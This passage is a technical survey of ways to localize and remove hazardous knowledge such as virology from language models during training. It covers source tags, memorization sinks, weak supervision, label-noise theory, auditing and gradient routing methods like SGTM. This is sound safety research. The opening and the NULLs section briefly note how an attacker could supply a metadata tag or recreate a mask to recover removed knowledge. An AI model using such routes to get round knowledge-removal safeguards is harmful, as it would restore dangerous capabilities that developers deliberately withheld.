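Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on English-language news from four continents, with and without tags for the URL, country and continent. Their test questions had different correct answers in different countries, such as which agency publishes the census. With the country in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with tags shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of question pairs, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without them. The tags helped the model choose between facts, but the facts for every region stayed in one shared set of weights. If tags worked the same way for virology, an attacker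 could supply the right tag, and might not need one if training ended with an untagged phase like MeCo's.

Metadata could still help to label the corpus, though a site name is a weak label for a subject. *Beyond URLs* (Fan et al.) reports that the site name mostly reflects format and quality, while the rest of the address usually reflects the topic. Reviewing sites by hand would also leave many documents unlabelled. In the corpus that Gao and colleagues used, the largest 2% of sites held 65% of the documents. The other 35% were spread over the remaining sites, most of which had fewer than 100 documents each.

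### Giving each source its own neurons

A source label can be exact because the developer can read it from a record without judging the content. In NULLs (Natively Unlearnable LLMs), a design by Ghosal and colleagues, the label determines which neurons take part in training.

The design changes only the feedforward layers. A neuron in such a layer is one intermediate value, with the weights leading into and out of it. "Backbone" neurons are active for every document, while each "sink" neuron is active for only some documents. In the Wikipedia experiment, each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sink neurons.

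1. The developer decides what counts as a source and gives each one an identifier. For Wikipedia, each article was a source and its title was the identifier.
2. The identifier is the starting value for a pseudo-random number generator, a program that always turns the same starting value into the same random-looking numbers. These numbers pick 100 of the 8,000 sinks.
3. When the model trains on the article, a mask multiplies the output of the other 7,900 sinks by zero. They contribute nothing to the prediction, so they receive no gradient from the article.
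4. The backbone neurons and the 100 chosen sinks learn in the usual way, as do the attention layers and the rest of the network.
5. To remove the article, the developer stops using its mask. The weights do not change. Alternatively, the developer can set the weights of its 100 sinks to zero permanently.

This procedure does not specify which facts belong in the sinks. Ghosal and colleagues explain the separation by interference. The backbone learns from every article, so updates from other articles tend to overwrite a fact that appears in only one. A given sink is active for only 100/8,000 = 1.25% of the articles, or about 75,000 out of 6 million, so it is exposed to far less interference. The sinks learn the fact first, which leaves the backbone little to learn from it. When many articles repeat a fact, they keep reinforcing it in the backbone.

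An earlier experiment in *Memorization Sinks* supports this account. The researchers showed models the same story every 40 training steps. An ordinary model repeatedly learned and forgot the story, while a model with sinks forgot less.

In that study, the separation survived when 10% of a story's repetitions had an inconsistent identifier, but it was clearly weaker at 50%. The models were small and trained on children's stories, and the errors were random. On the web, an article copied to several sites could get a different identifier on each one, so the same text can be treated as several sources even when the record of where each copy came from is correct.

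### What removal did to Wikipedia facts

Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on seven passes through about 6 million Wikipedia articles. They turned sentences from these articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and divided the probability of the right answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones. They counted a fact as known if this "truth ratio" was above 1.

To simulate removing an article, they replaced its mask with the mask of the most similar article. They compared the result with a model trained without the article and sorted the facts into three categories.

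| Category | Definition | After switching off the article's mask |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Only this article states it, and the retrained model does not know it | Mostly lost |
| Inferred | Only this article states it, but the retrained model can still predict it | Kept |
| Shared | Several articles state it | Kept |

The retrained model showed the same pattern. Two standard unlearning methods, which train a finished model to give the article's text a lower probability, damaged the model's knowledge of facts in similar articles about as fast as its knowledge of facts in the article itself. The NULLs model also did about as well as an ordinary model on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0% against 55.5%.

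The overlap between masks affects both how much the model remembers and how well removal works. On a quarter of Wikipedia, Ghosal and colleagues kept 100 active sinks per article and varied the size of the pool. With a smaller pool, where each sink serves more articles, the model remembered less with the correct mask on. With the mask off, it remembered more than the retrained model did, which suggests that some article-specific knowledge had entered the backbone, though the difference stayed small throughout. Giving each article more sinks without changing the overlap let the model remember much more but had no consistent effect on removal.

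Overlap matters more if the developer deletes weights permanently, which these tests did not do. Permanent deletion is attractive when outsiders may obtain the model, because anyone with the weights and the mask generator could recreate a mask from an article's title. But zeroing one article's sinks also deletes about 1.25% of every other article's sinks. After k deletions, the share left to an article that should stay is about

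$$(1 - 0.0125)^k$$

This falls to half after 55 articles and to almost zero after 1,000. With these settings, permanent deletion could work for a few takedown requests but not for a subject covered in thousands of articles.

### An exact source label is a noisy concept label

Keeping facts that also appear in other sources is appropriate when answering a takedown request, but not when removing virology knowledge for safety. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that rewards unlearning methods for keeping such shared facts. Its document sets describe some of the same facts in different styles. Most of the nine methods tested could remove one set's wording, but they often failed to remove the deeper knowledge without harming the shared facts.

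In the earlier safeguard example, fifty documents explain a dangerous technique. Each document's source label correctly gives its origin but doesn't show whether it explains the technique. A person or classifier still has to judge that, and either can make mistakes. If a classifier has a 2% chance of missing each document, independently of the others, it has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of missing at least one.

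A complete list might not help either. If each of the fifty documents is a separate source, the technique is a shared fact, and shared facts accumulate in the backbone. Switching off all fifty masks would then leave the technique in the model. Ghosal and colleagues removed one source at a time, so they did not test this case, but it follows from their explanation of why the method works.

The most widely discussed knowledge is probably the hardest to remove source by source. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) applied unlearning to the claims of scientific papers and found that the effect carried over to paraphrases more often for papers with few citations. Its proposed explanation is that later publications repeat the claims of a highly cited paper, so the model has also learned them indirectly.

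Like document labels, source labels are too coarse to separate the contents of a single document. If a review article contains one dangerous protocol, switching off the article's mask would also remove any ordinary medical knowledge found only in that article. Unlearning after training does not avoid the problem, since *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that a single fact was harder to unlearn when the same chunk of training text also contained facts to keep.

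One remedy is to treat the whole concept as a single source, so that all virology documents share one mask. Ghosal and colleagues tried something close to this by sorting a web corpus into 5,000 clusters by meaning and adding the seven Harry Potter books as one more cluster. With the books' mask off, the model predicted their text about as poorly as a model that had never trained on them, and it relearned the text no faster. But the comparison model had trained on the same web corpus, including any text about Harry Potter in it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can remove seven known books, but it doesn't show that the method can remove everything the model learned about their subject.

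Ghosal and colleagues tested removing only sources they had defined before training, and they describe removal requests that do not match a predefined source as an open problem. A developer who wants one mask for virology must therefore identify the virology documents before training, which again requires a concept label for each document.

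## Combining weak labels and measuring their errors

A developer rarely has one good labeller for a concept like virology, but can often assemble several mediocre ones, such as a keyword list, a list of websites, a small classifier and a prompted language model. Weak supervision combines their labels and estimates how often each labeller is wrong, without anyone labelling documents by hand. But the estimates rest on assumptions that concept labels often violate, so people still have to read a sample of the corpus. For a rare concept, that sample must be very large.

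### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The idea goes back to medical records, where observers may disagree about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in this situation. The method starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority answer for each patient. It measures how often each observer departs from that guess, then recalculates the probability of each possible answer, giving reliable observers more weight. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

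Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, replaced the observers with small programs called labelling functions. Each function votes for or against a label, or abstains. Abstaining suits keyword lists, since a page containing "filovirus" is probably about virology, while a page without the word could be about anything. In their simplest model, function i votes on a share β of the documents and is right in a share α of its votes. If both classes are equally common, the joint probability of the votes Λ and the true label Y is

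$$P(\Lambda, Y) = \frac{1}{2}\prod_i p_i, \qquad p_i = \begin{cases} \beta_i\,\alpha_i & \text{right vote} \\ \beta_i\,(1-\alpha_i) & \text{wrong vote} \\ 1-\beta_i & \text{no vote} \end{cases}$$

A program finds the values of α and β that make the observed votes most likely, and turns each document's votes into a probability. A classifier then trains on those probabilities.

Snorkel, a software framework for this kind of labelling, fits such a model and can account for correlations between labellers. *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025) used Snorkel to combine the votes of vision-language models looking for erosion channels. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) had language models write the labelling functions. The closest precedent for concept labelling is *Comprehensively identifying Long Covid articles with human-in-the-loop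 machine learning* (2022), which used weak supervision to find research papers on a single topic.

A shortcut by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, makes it easier to see where the accuracy estimates come from. Write each vote and each true label as +1 or −1, and let a be the average product of a labeller's vote and the true label. This equals twice the labeller's accuracy minus one, so it is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses. If labellers 1 and 2 make their errors independently, the average product of their votes, e₁₂, equals a₁a₂. Anyone can calculate e₁₂ from the votes alone. Three labellers give three such equations, and solving them gives

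$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{e_{12}\,e_{13}}{e_{23}}}$$

Suppose that half the documents in a pool are forget data. A language model labels 90% of them correctly, a small classifier 80% and a keyword list 70%, and each is equally accurate on forget and retain documents. The developer knows none of this, but can see that the language model agrees with the classifier on 74% of documents and with the keyword list on 66%, while the classifier and the keyword list agree on 62%. The average products for these pairs are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the language model, the formula gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same formula recovers the other two accuracies.

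### When labellers share their mistakes

This calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that among documents with the same true label, one labeller's vote carries no information about another's. Suppose instead that the classifier learned from documents the keyword list selected, and that both are now wrong on the same 15% of documents, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. With their accuracies unchanged, they agree on 80% of documents instead of 62%.

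| Labeller | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if two labellers share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Classifier | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Keyword list | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The language model is the most accurate labeller, but its estimated accuracy is now the lowest. When the classifier and the keyword list outvote the language model, the estimates imply a 98% chance that the majority is right, but the majority is actually right about a third of the time.

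You can't detect this error from the votes, because the three wrong accuracies reproduce the three agreement rates exactly. A fourth labeller would help, since different groups of three would then give conflicting estimates. Ratner and colleagues let users list the dependencies they know about, and *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) presents a method for inferring them from the votes. Neither remedy works if every labeller misses the same cases, because then they all agree on the wrong answer.

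Labellers for the same concept are often built from the same source. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list and classifier both drew on the WMDP papers, so both could miss a text unlike those papers.

Adding language models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per item. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

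$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

With φ = 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Weighting the votes by accuracy or with Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

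Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two responses. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as would be expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. These tasks differ from recognizing virology, so the exact figures will not carry over, but a developer should not treat unanimous agreement among language models as proof that a label is right.

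Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model the shared influences directly in *CARE*, and report up to 26.8% less error than other ways of combining judges. Their method separates the scores into several hidden factors, one of which should be the true quality. By default, it treats the strongest factor that the judges share as this quality. For a virology filter, that factor might be whether a page mentions viruses, but the developer wants to know whether it teaches virology. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the default may fail.

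Labellers also agree on almost every document when a concept is rare, because nearly all the documents are retain data. If three programs each marked a random 0.2% of a corpus, each pair would agree on 99.6% of documents, and the formula above would give each program an accuracy of 99.8%. Estimating the miss rate and false alarm rate separately, as Dawid and Skene's model does, avoids this mistake but makes shared false alarms more harmful. In the invented corpus of 10 billion documents, two labellers with independent false alarm rates of 0.1% would both wrongly mark only about 10,000 documents. If both tended to mark news about COVID-19, they might share a million false alarms, and a model that assumed independence would probably count most of these as forget data.

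### Three models of label noise

Weak supervision usually ends with training a classifier on imperfect labels. Theory about such training starts with an assumption about which examples are mislabeled. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) distinguish three cases.

| Noise model | What the chance of an error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | Every label has a 5% chance of being wrong |
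| Class-conditional | The true class | Labels miss 2% of forget data and wrongly mark 0.1% of retain data, whatever the text is about |
| Instance-dependent | The true class and the content | Labels miss 1% of English papers but 60% of Russian forum posts |

Misses under the first two models are random label errors, because they affect forget data regardless of its content. Systematic label errors require the third model, instance-dependent noise. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains that this model is much harder to work with because the noise must be described by functions of the input, whereas class-conditional noise can be described by a few constants.

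For class-conditional noise, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived a corrected loss that cancels the label errors on average. Let ℓ_F be the classifier's loss on a document if the correct answer is "forget", and ℓ_R its loss if the correct answer is "retain". With miss rate m and false alarm rate f, the corrected losses are

$$\tilde{\ell}_{\text{marked}} = \frac{(1-f)\,\ell_F - m\,\ell_R}{1-m-f}, \qquad \tilde{\ell}_{\text{unmarked}} = \frac{(1-m)\,\ell_R - f\,\ell_F}{1-m-f}$$

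If the classifier gives a forget document a 90% chance of being forget data, the true loss is 0.11, and the loss for the opposite answer would be 2.30. With a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the corrected loss is −0.99 if the document is marked and 2.67 if it is not. Neither value is close to the true loss, but the document has a 70% chance of being marked, so the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.99) + 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.11, the same as the true loss.

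The correction assumes that the developer knows m and f, that m + f is less than 1, and that within each class, errors do not depend on content. When m and f are unknown, Natarajan and colleagues try several values and keep those that work best on held-out noisy data. On an artificial dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels wrong.

Without a correction, a classifier trained on labels with many misses marks too few documents as forget data. If the labels miss 30% of forget documents and contain no false alarms, the classifier that best fits them marks a document only if its true chance of being forget data is above 0.5/0.7, or 71%. At a miss rate of 50%, it would mark nothing. Lowering the threshold fixes this if the errors are random.

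Zhu and colleagues concluded that when label noise is instance-dependent, ignoring it and training as usual is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case, but only because no strategy does well there. If wrong labels outnumber right ones on some kind of document, a method that sees only those labels cannot be guaranteed to learn the right answer. When such documents make up a share ε of the data, the worst-case increase in error for a two-class problem is at least ε/2. The Russian forum posts with a 60% miss rate are an example of such documents, so a better training algorithm would not solve the problem there.

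### Learning from marked and unmarked documents

A developer may trust the labels on a small set of forget documents but know little about the rest of the corpus. Positive-unlabelled learning handles this case by treating unlabelled documents as unknown rather than as retain data.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, found a simple way to do this. Let y = 1 mean that a document x is forget data and s = 1 that it has a mark. Assume that only forget documents have marks, and that each one had the same chance c of getting its mark. Then

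$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{P(s=1 \mid x)}{c}$$

An ordinary classifier can learn P(s = 1 | x), the chance that a document has a mark. Dividing this by c gives the chance that the document is forget data. To estimate c, the developer averages the classifier's output over marked documents held out from training. In an artificial example where c was 0.2, Elkan and Noto estimated it as 0.193 from only 20 such documents.

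Since c is the recall of the labels, this would give a developer what they need if the marked documents are a random sample of all forget documents. That is a strong assumption, though Elkan and Noto point out that progress is impossible without some assumption about which positives have labels. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that people often label positives that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

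Suppose that half the forget data consists of papers and half of forum posts, and that the labels mark 90% of the papers and 10% of the posts. The true recall is then 50%. A classifier that could distinguish both kinds from retain data perfectly would give papers a 0.9 chance of being marked and posts a 0.1 chance. But 90% of the marked documents are papers, so the average predicted chance over marked documents is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The developer would estimate a miss rate of 18% when the true rate is 50%.

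For a classifier this good, uneven labelling always makes recall look better than it is, because the kinds of document that the labels catch most often also dominate the average. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, propose the weaker assumption that the chance of a label may depend on certain attributes. In the example, treating papers and posts separately would make the estimate correct, but the developer would have to know in advance that the distinction matters. The developer would also have to remove the false alarms from the marked set before using the method, because half the marked documents in the invented corpus are retain data.

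### Why the labels cannot reveal errors that depend on content

With instance-dependent noise, different combinations of true labels and error rates can produce the same observed labels. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which a certain kind of item receives a positive label 70% of the time. All of these items could be positive, with 30% of their labels wrong, or 70% of them could be positive, with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 23.3% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 ≈ 0.7). More labels of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

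The same ambiguity affects a virology filter that marks 2% of the posts on a foreign-language forum. The filter could be perfect if 2% of the posts teach virology, or it could be missing 98% of the virology posts if the whole forum is devoted to the subject.

Extra assumptions can resolve the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues prove that three informative labels per item are enough if their errors are independent, and that fewer are not. Independent errors are hard to get from software, since rerunning a keyword list on the same document returns the same answer. A developer can instead pool similar documents. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar items have similar error rates. But a measure of similarity learned from faulty labels may also be faulty, and these assumptions cannot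 be checked with the labels alone.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that learning from noisy samples is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. To get clean samples, a developer needs experts to read documents.

### What changes when a label steers training

All this theory concerns classifiers trained to predict labels, with success measured by accuracy. In knowledge localization, the label instead determines which weights a document updates, and success depends on what the shared parameters learn.

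Average accuracy has little to do with how well labels localize knowledge. The virology labels in the invented corpus contain 200,000 misses and 9.99 million false alarms among 10 billion documents, so they are 99.9% accurate. A labeller that marked nothing would make 10 million errors and be slightly more accurate, but all the virology knowledge would enter the shared parameters. A labeller can therefore have an error rate guaranteed to be within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible and still miss every virology document.

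Methods based on simpler noise models can work well on average and still fail on a small group of documents. For a safeguard, that group may contain the knowledge the developer most wants to remove. This weakens a common defence of the simpler models, which is that they work well in practice. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) notes such success for methods based on class-conditional noise, even where the noise may vary between examples.

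Part of the mathematics does carry over. Suppose the developer wants the shared parameters to receive, on average, only the gradient from retain data. The algebra behind Natarajan and colleagues' correction gives the weights for each document's gradient:

$$w_{\text{unmarked}} = \frac{1-m}{1-m-f}, \qquad w_{\text{marked}} = \frac{-m}{1-m-f}$$

With a miss rate of 2% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the weights are about 1.001 for unmarked documents and −0.020 for marked ones. The negative weight trains the shared parameters to predict marked documents slightly worse, which cancels what they learn from missed ones. But this works only if the model learns the same things from missed and marked documents. For example, training on marked English papers cannot cancel a technique that appears only in missed forum posts. The original result also requires a loss with an upper limit, but a language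 model's loss can grow without limit when training pushes it up.

Absorption complicates the comparison in the other direction, because it can make a missed document less harmful than one would expect from the label theory. In either case, the developer needs to know how many forget documents the labels missed and what those documents contain.

### Auditing the unmarked pool

The direct way to find out is to read a random sample of unmarked documents. In the invented corpus, the 200,000 missed documents are spread among 9.98 billion unmarked ones, or about one in 50,000. If q is this share, the chance that n random reviews include at least one missed document is

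$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

For a 95% chance of finding at least one missed document, n must be about 3/q, or 150,000 reviews. At two minutes each, these would take 5,000 hours and turn up about three missed documents. Estimating the number of missed documents to within about 20% would require finding around 100 of them, which would take 5 million reviews.

A smaller audit that finds no missed documents can be misleading. If n reviews find none, the 95% upper limit on the share of missed documents is still about 3/n. The table combines this limit with the 9.8 million correctly labeled forget documents.

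| Random reviews without a find | Missed documents still possible | Lowest recall still possible | Chance of no find if the labels miss 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 million | 50% | 94% |
| 30,000 | 1 million | 91% | 55% |
| 150,000 | 200,000 | 98% | 5% |

A developer could read 3,000 unmarked documents and find no virology even if the labels miss half the forget data. Precision, the share of marked documents that are forget data, is much easier to measure. Since it is about half here, reading 400 marked documents would estimate it to within about five percentage points.

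Reviewers' mistakes matter when the target is this rare. If a reviewer wrongly flags one retain document in 1,000, 150,000 reviews produce about 150 false positives and three real finds. A second expert can check everything flagged, but nobody will recheck the documents the reviewer passed as harmless. If the reviewer misses a fifth of real cases, the sample must be a quarter larger.

A language model could read 150,000 documents far more cheaply than people could, with experts checking what it finds. But it may miss the same forget documents as the labeller, especially if a similar model helped label the classifier's training data. Before relying on it, the developer should test it on known forget documents that the labels missed.

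The sample should also account for document length. A model learns more from a missed textbook than from a missed forum post, so a developer who wants to estimate the number of missed tokens can draw documents with probability proportional to their length.

### Looking where misses are likely

Sampling by classifier score makes an audit much more efficient at finding missed documents that the classifier almost marked. Suppose 90% of the missed documents are among the 1% of unmarked documents with the highest scores. If about one in 550 of these high-scoring documents is a miss, reviewing roughly 1,700 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developer can then lower the threshold or add the missed documents found to the classifier's training data.

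The classifier wrongly gives the remaining 20,000 missed documents low scores. They are spread among 9.88 billion others, about one in 494,000, so finding even one with 95% probability would take almost 1.5 million random reviews. If the developer reads 10,000 of these low-scoring documents and finds no misses, up to 3 million could remain. If the developer finds one, the estimate would be 988,000 misses, about five times as many as the whole corpus contains, because each reviewed document represents 988,000 others.

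The developer could also test the labels on documents already known to be forget data. Virologists could collect these texts without using the classifier or its keywords, and the developer could then check how many the labels mark. If the labels mark all of 150 randomly chosen texts of one kind, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate for that kind is about 2%. This takes 150 documents instead of 150,000 because every document in the test is forget data. Separate sets for forum posts, lecture notes and other languages would show where the labels fail, but the miss rate would remain unknown for any kind of text the virologists did not think to collect.

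Some recent methods search for wrong labels automatically. Confident learning trains models on part of a dataset and flags examples in the rest whose labels conflict with the models' predictions. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, need only the finished classifier and its training data. For each example, they record which weights the gradient would change most and compare this pattern with the average for each class. They flag the example if the pattern fits better after they switch its label to the closest other class. The share of flagged examples serves as an estimate of the error rate, and it is related to the true rate by

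$$\text{estimated error rate} = \text{true error rate} \times \frac{\text{recall of the flags}}{\text{precision of the flags}}$$

The method separated wrong labels from right ones well on images but less well on text, with average scores of 0.95 and 0.72 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In text tasks where about 40% of the labels were wrong, its estimate of that share mostly fell to between 1% and 12% once the classifier had learned the wrong labels.

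Those datasets also had far more errors than an unmarked web pool would. On a set of clean images, Li and colleagues' method flagged 0.2% of the labels and confident learning flagged 0.3%. A false-flag rate of 0.2% would produce 20 million false flags among the unmarked documents in the invented corpus, a hundred for every real miss. The flags could still help to rank documents for review. Confident learning is also weak at detecting systematic errors. If every Russian virology text in the training data is labeled as retain data, models trained on any part of that data will tend to predict the same wrong label.

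An audit is stronger when some of its evidence comes from outside the labels and the models' judgements. *SALUS* (2026) uses weak supervision to combine several imperfect checks for errors in benchmarks that pair questions with database queries. One check uses the results of running the query, which do not depend on a language model's judgement of the text. Virology labels have no equivalent test, so an expert has to judge whether a document teaches the concept.

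## Training so that labels decide which parameters learn

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients for the update. A label can control which parameters take part in the prediction, which ones learn from the document, or both. This choice determines how much harm a wrong label does.

### One expert per domain

DEMix uses the label in both passes. In each feedforward layer, expert j gets the weight

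$$g_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where d is the document's domain. Only the matching expert helps to predict the document, so no other expert learns from it. Every document also updates the attention layers and the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens.

Suppose a model has one expert for virology and another for everything else. Virology papers labelled as virology train the virology expert, and so do soup recipes mislabelled as virology. A virology paper that isn't labelled as virology trains the general expert. The virology expert is switched off during that training, so what it has already learned can't reduce what the general expert learns from the paper. Cloud and colleagues give this as the reason DEMix shows no absorption.

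The design also needs plenty of text for each domain, which Gururangan and colleagues assumed was available in their experiments. An expert trained on only 0.1% of a corpus has to learn much of its basic English from that text, because the general expert is never active at the same time.

### Masking the gradient

Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged, so every parameter takes part in every prediction. The label affects only the backward pass. A network can be drawn as a graph in which each node v passes its output to later nodes u. Ordinary training finds the effect of v on the loss L by adding up its effects through all of these later nodes. Cloud and colleagues multiply each term by a weight α that depends on the training example z:

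$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

The tildes mark derivatives that include these weights. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along a connection, and a negative weight reverses it, which trains the affected parameters to predict the example worse.

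In their main removal experiment, they used a 28-million-parameter model and treated any children's story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland as forget data. The experiment had three steps.

1. Expand. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five feedforward layers. These were the removable parameters.
2. Route. They trained the model from scratch. In forget stories, the new neurons learned normally, while the original neurons in those layers received a reduced or reversed gradient on words typical of such stories.
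3. Ablate. They deleted the new neurons and fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories to repair the damage, which usually took one or two steps.

The gradient weight in the second step depended on how much more common a word was in forget stories than in other stories. "Tree" appeared only in forget stories and got a weight of −0.75. "Bird" was about four times as common in forget stories, which works out to a weight of about 0.27, and "water" kept a weight of almost 1. The noise correction described earlier also gave marked documents a negative weight, but it was only −0.020 for the invented corpus, so −0.75 does far more than cancel the effect of a few missed documents.

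A forest story that isn't labeled as one counts as retain data and updates both the original and new neurons at full strength. If a story about a bird at sea is wrongly labeled as a forest story, the original neurons still learn normally from "water" but learn less from "bird". Weighting individual words therefore limits the harm from false positives.

Absorption can make a missed story less harmful than you would expect from its full-strength gradient. Cloud and colleagues think this happens because the trained new neurons also reduce the error on unlabelled forest stories, which leaves the original neurons less to learn. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of the correct next token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the new neurons raise the probability of "tree" from 10% to 80%, this gradient shrinks from −0.9 to −0.2, and the updates to the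 original neurons get smaller too.

Deleting the new neurons can also damage unrelated abilities, because the model was never trained to work without them. When Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, deleting the neurons raised the loss on ordinary educational web text by 1.94. Fine-tuning for 32 steps brought the loss back to within 0.03 of its original value.

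### Three pools of training data

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) prepares a model during training for later ablation. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward neurons for biology. These removable parameters make up about 4.2 million of the model's 254 million parameters, or 1.7%. The training data falls into three pools.

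| Pool | Parameters used to predict | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | All | Removable only |
| Confident retain data | Shared only, with the removable ones set to zero | Shared only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled data | All | All |

Training on the confident retain pool prepares the shared parameters to work without the removable ones after ablation. The pool doesn't need to be large. In the Wikipedia experiment, it was a random 10% of the articles not labelled as biology, and the other 90% went into the uncertain pool.

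SGTM also blocks the gradient in a different place. Leaving out the constant terms, a feedforward layer turns its input x into neuron activations h, and then into an output o:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x), \qquad o = W_2\, h$$

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to o, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = \delta\, h^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W_2^{\top}\,\delta$$

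The earlier version of gradient routing blocks the second gradient, ∂L/∂h, for the shared neurons. This stops a forget document from updating their part of W₁, but the document still updates their part of W₂, whose gradient depends only on δ and h. Blocking ∂L/∂h also removes part of the gradient that earlier layers learn from, including their removable parameters. SGTM instead computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the shared parameters to zero, which also prevents the W₂ update and leaves the other gradients unchanged.

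This change made a large difference on Wikipedia. The earlier version finished training with losses similar to those a biology-filtered model had reached 20% of the way through its own training. SGTM had a higher biology loss than filtering at any given loss on other subjects. When Shilov and colleagues let forget data update W₂ and the corresponding attention weights, the trade-off became worse than with filtering.

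### The compute ratio

Differences in loss are hard to interpret because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into amounts of training. They train an ordinary model on all the data as a baseline and record its loss on each domain throughout the run. For each domain, they fit a curve that gives the loss after s training steps:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

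A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the measurements. Solving for s gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach any loss ℓ:

$$L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

The compute ratio compares the tested model's final loss with the baseline's:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the tested model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the baseline})}$$

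A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training. A ratio above 1 means that the model does better than the finished baseline. Small differences in loss can produce large differences in the ratio. If s₀ is 0, a loss 5% above the baseline's gives a ratio of 0.61 when α is 0.1 and 0.38 when α is 0.05.

Complete removal does not bring the ratio down to 0, because a model also learns grammar and vocabulary from general text that help it predict virology text. Roland and colleagues tested this on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which they made removable. Models that had never trained on a removed topic still scored 0.78 on it. The filtered model's ratio is therefore a better target than 0.

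A model that performs poorly on everything can also have a low forget ratio. In the same experiment, DEMix scored 0.26 on removed topics, but only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the special topics it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this poor overall performance to the lack of a shared core.

Shilov and colleagues report a similar measure, the compute penalty, which is how much less compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 85% corresponds roughly to a compute ratio of 0.15. The two measures are not fully interchangeable because the penalty comes from a curve fitted to models of four sizes, while the ratio comes from a curve fitted to the training progress of one model size.

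### Modules beside a shared core

In gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the July 2026 method by Roland and colleagues, the domain modules work beside a large core that is always active. Each feedforward layer adds up the outputs of its active parts:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

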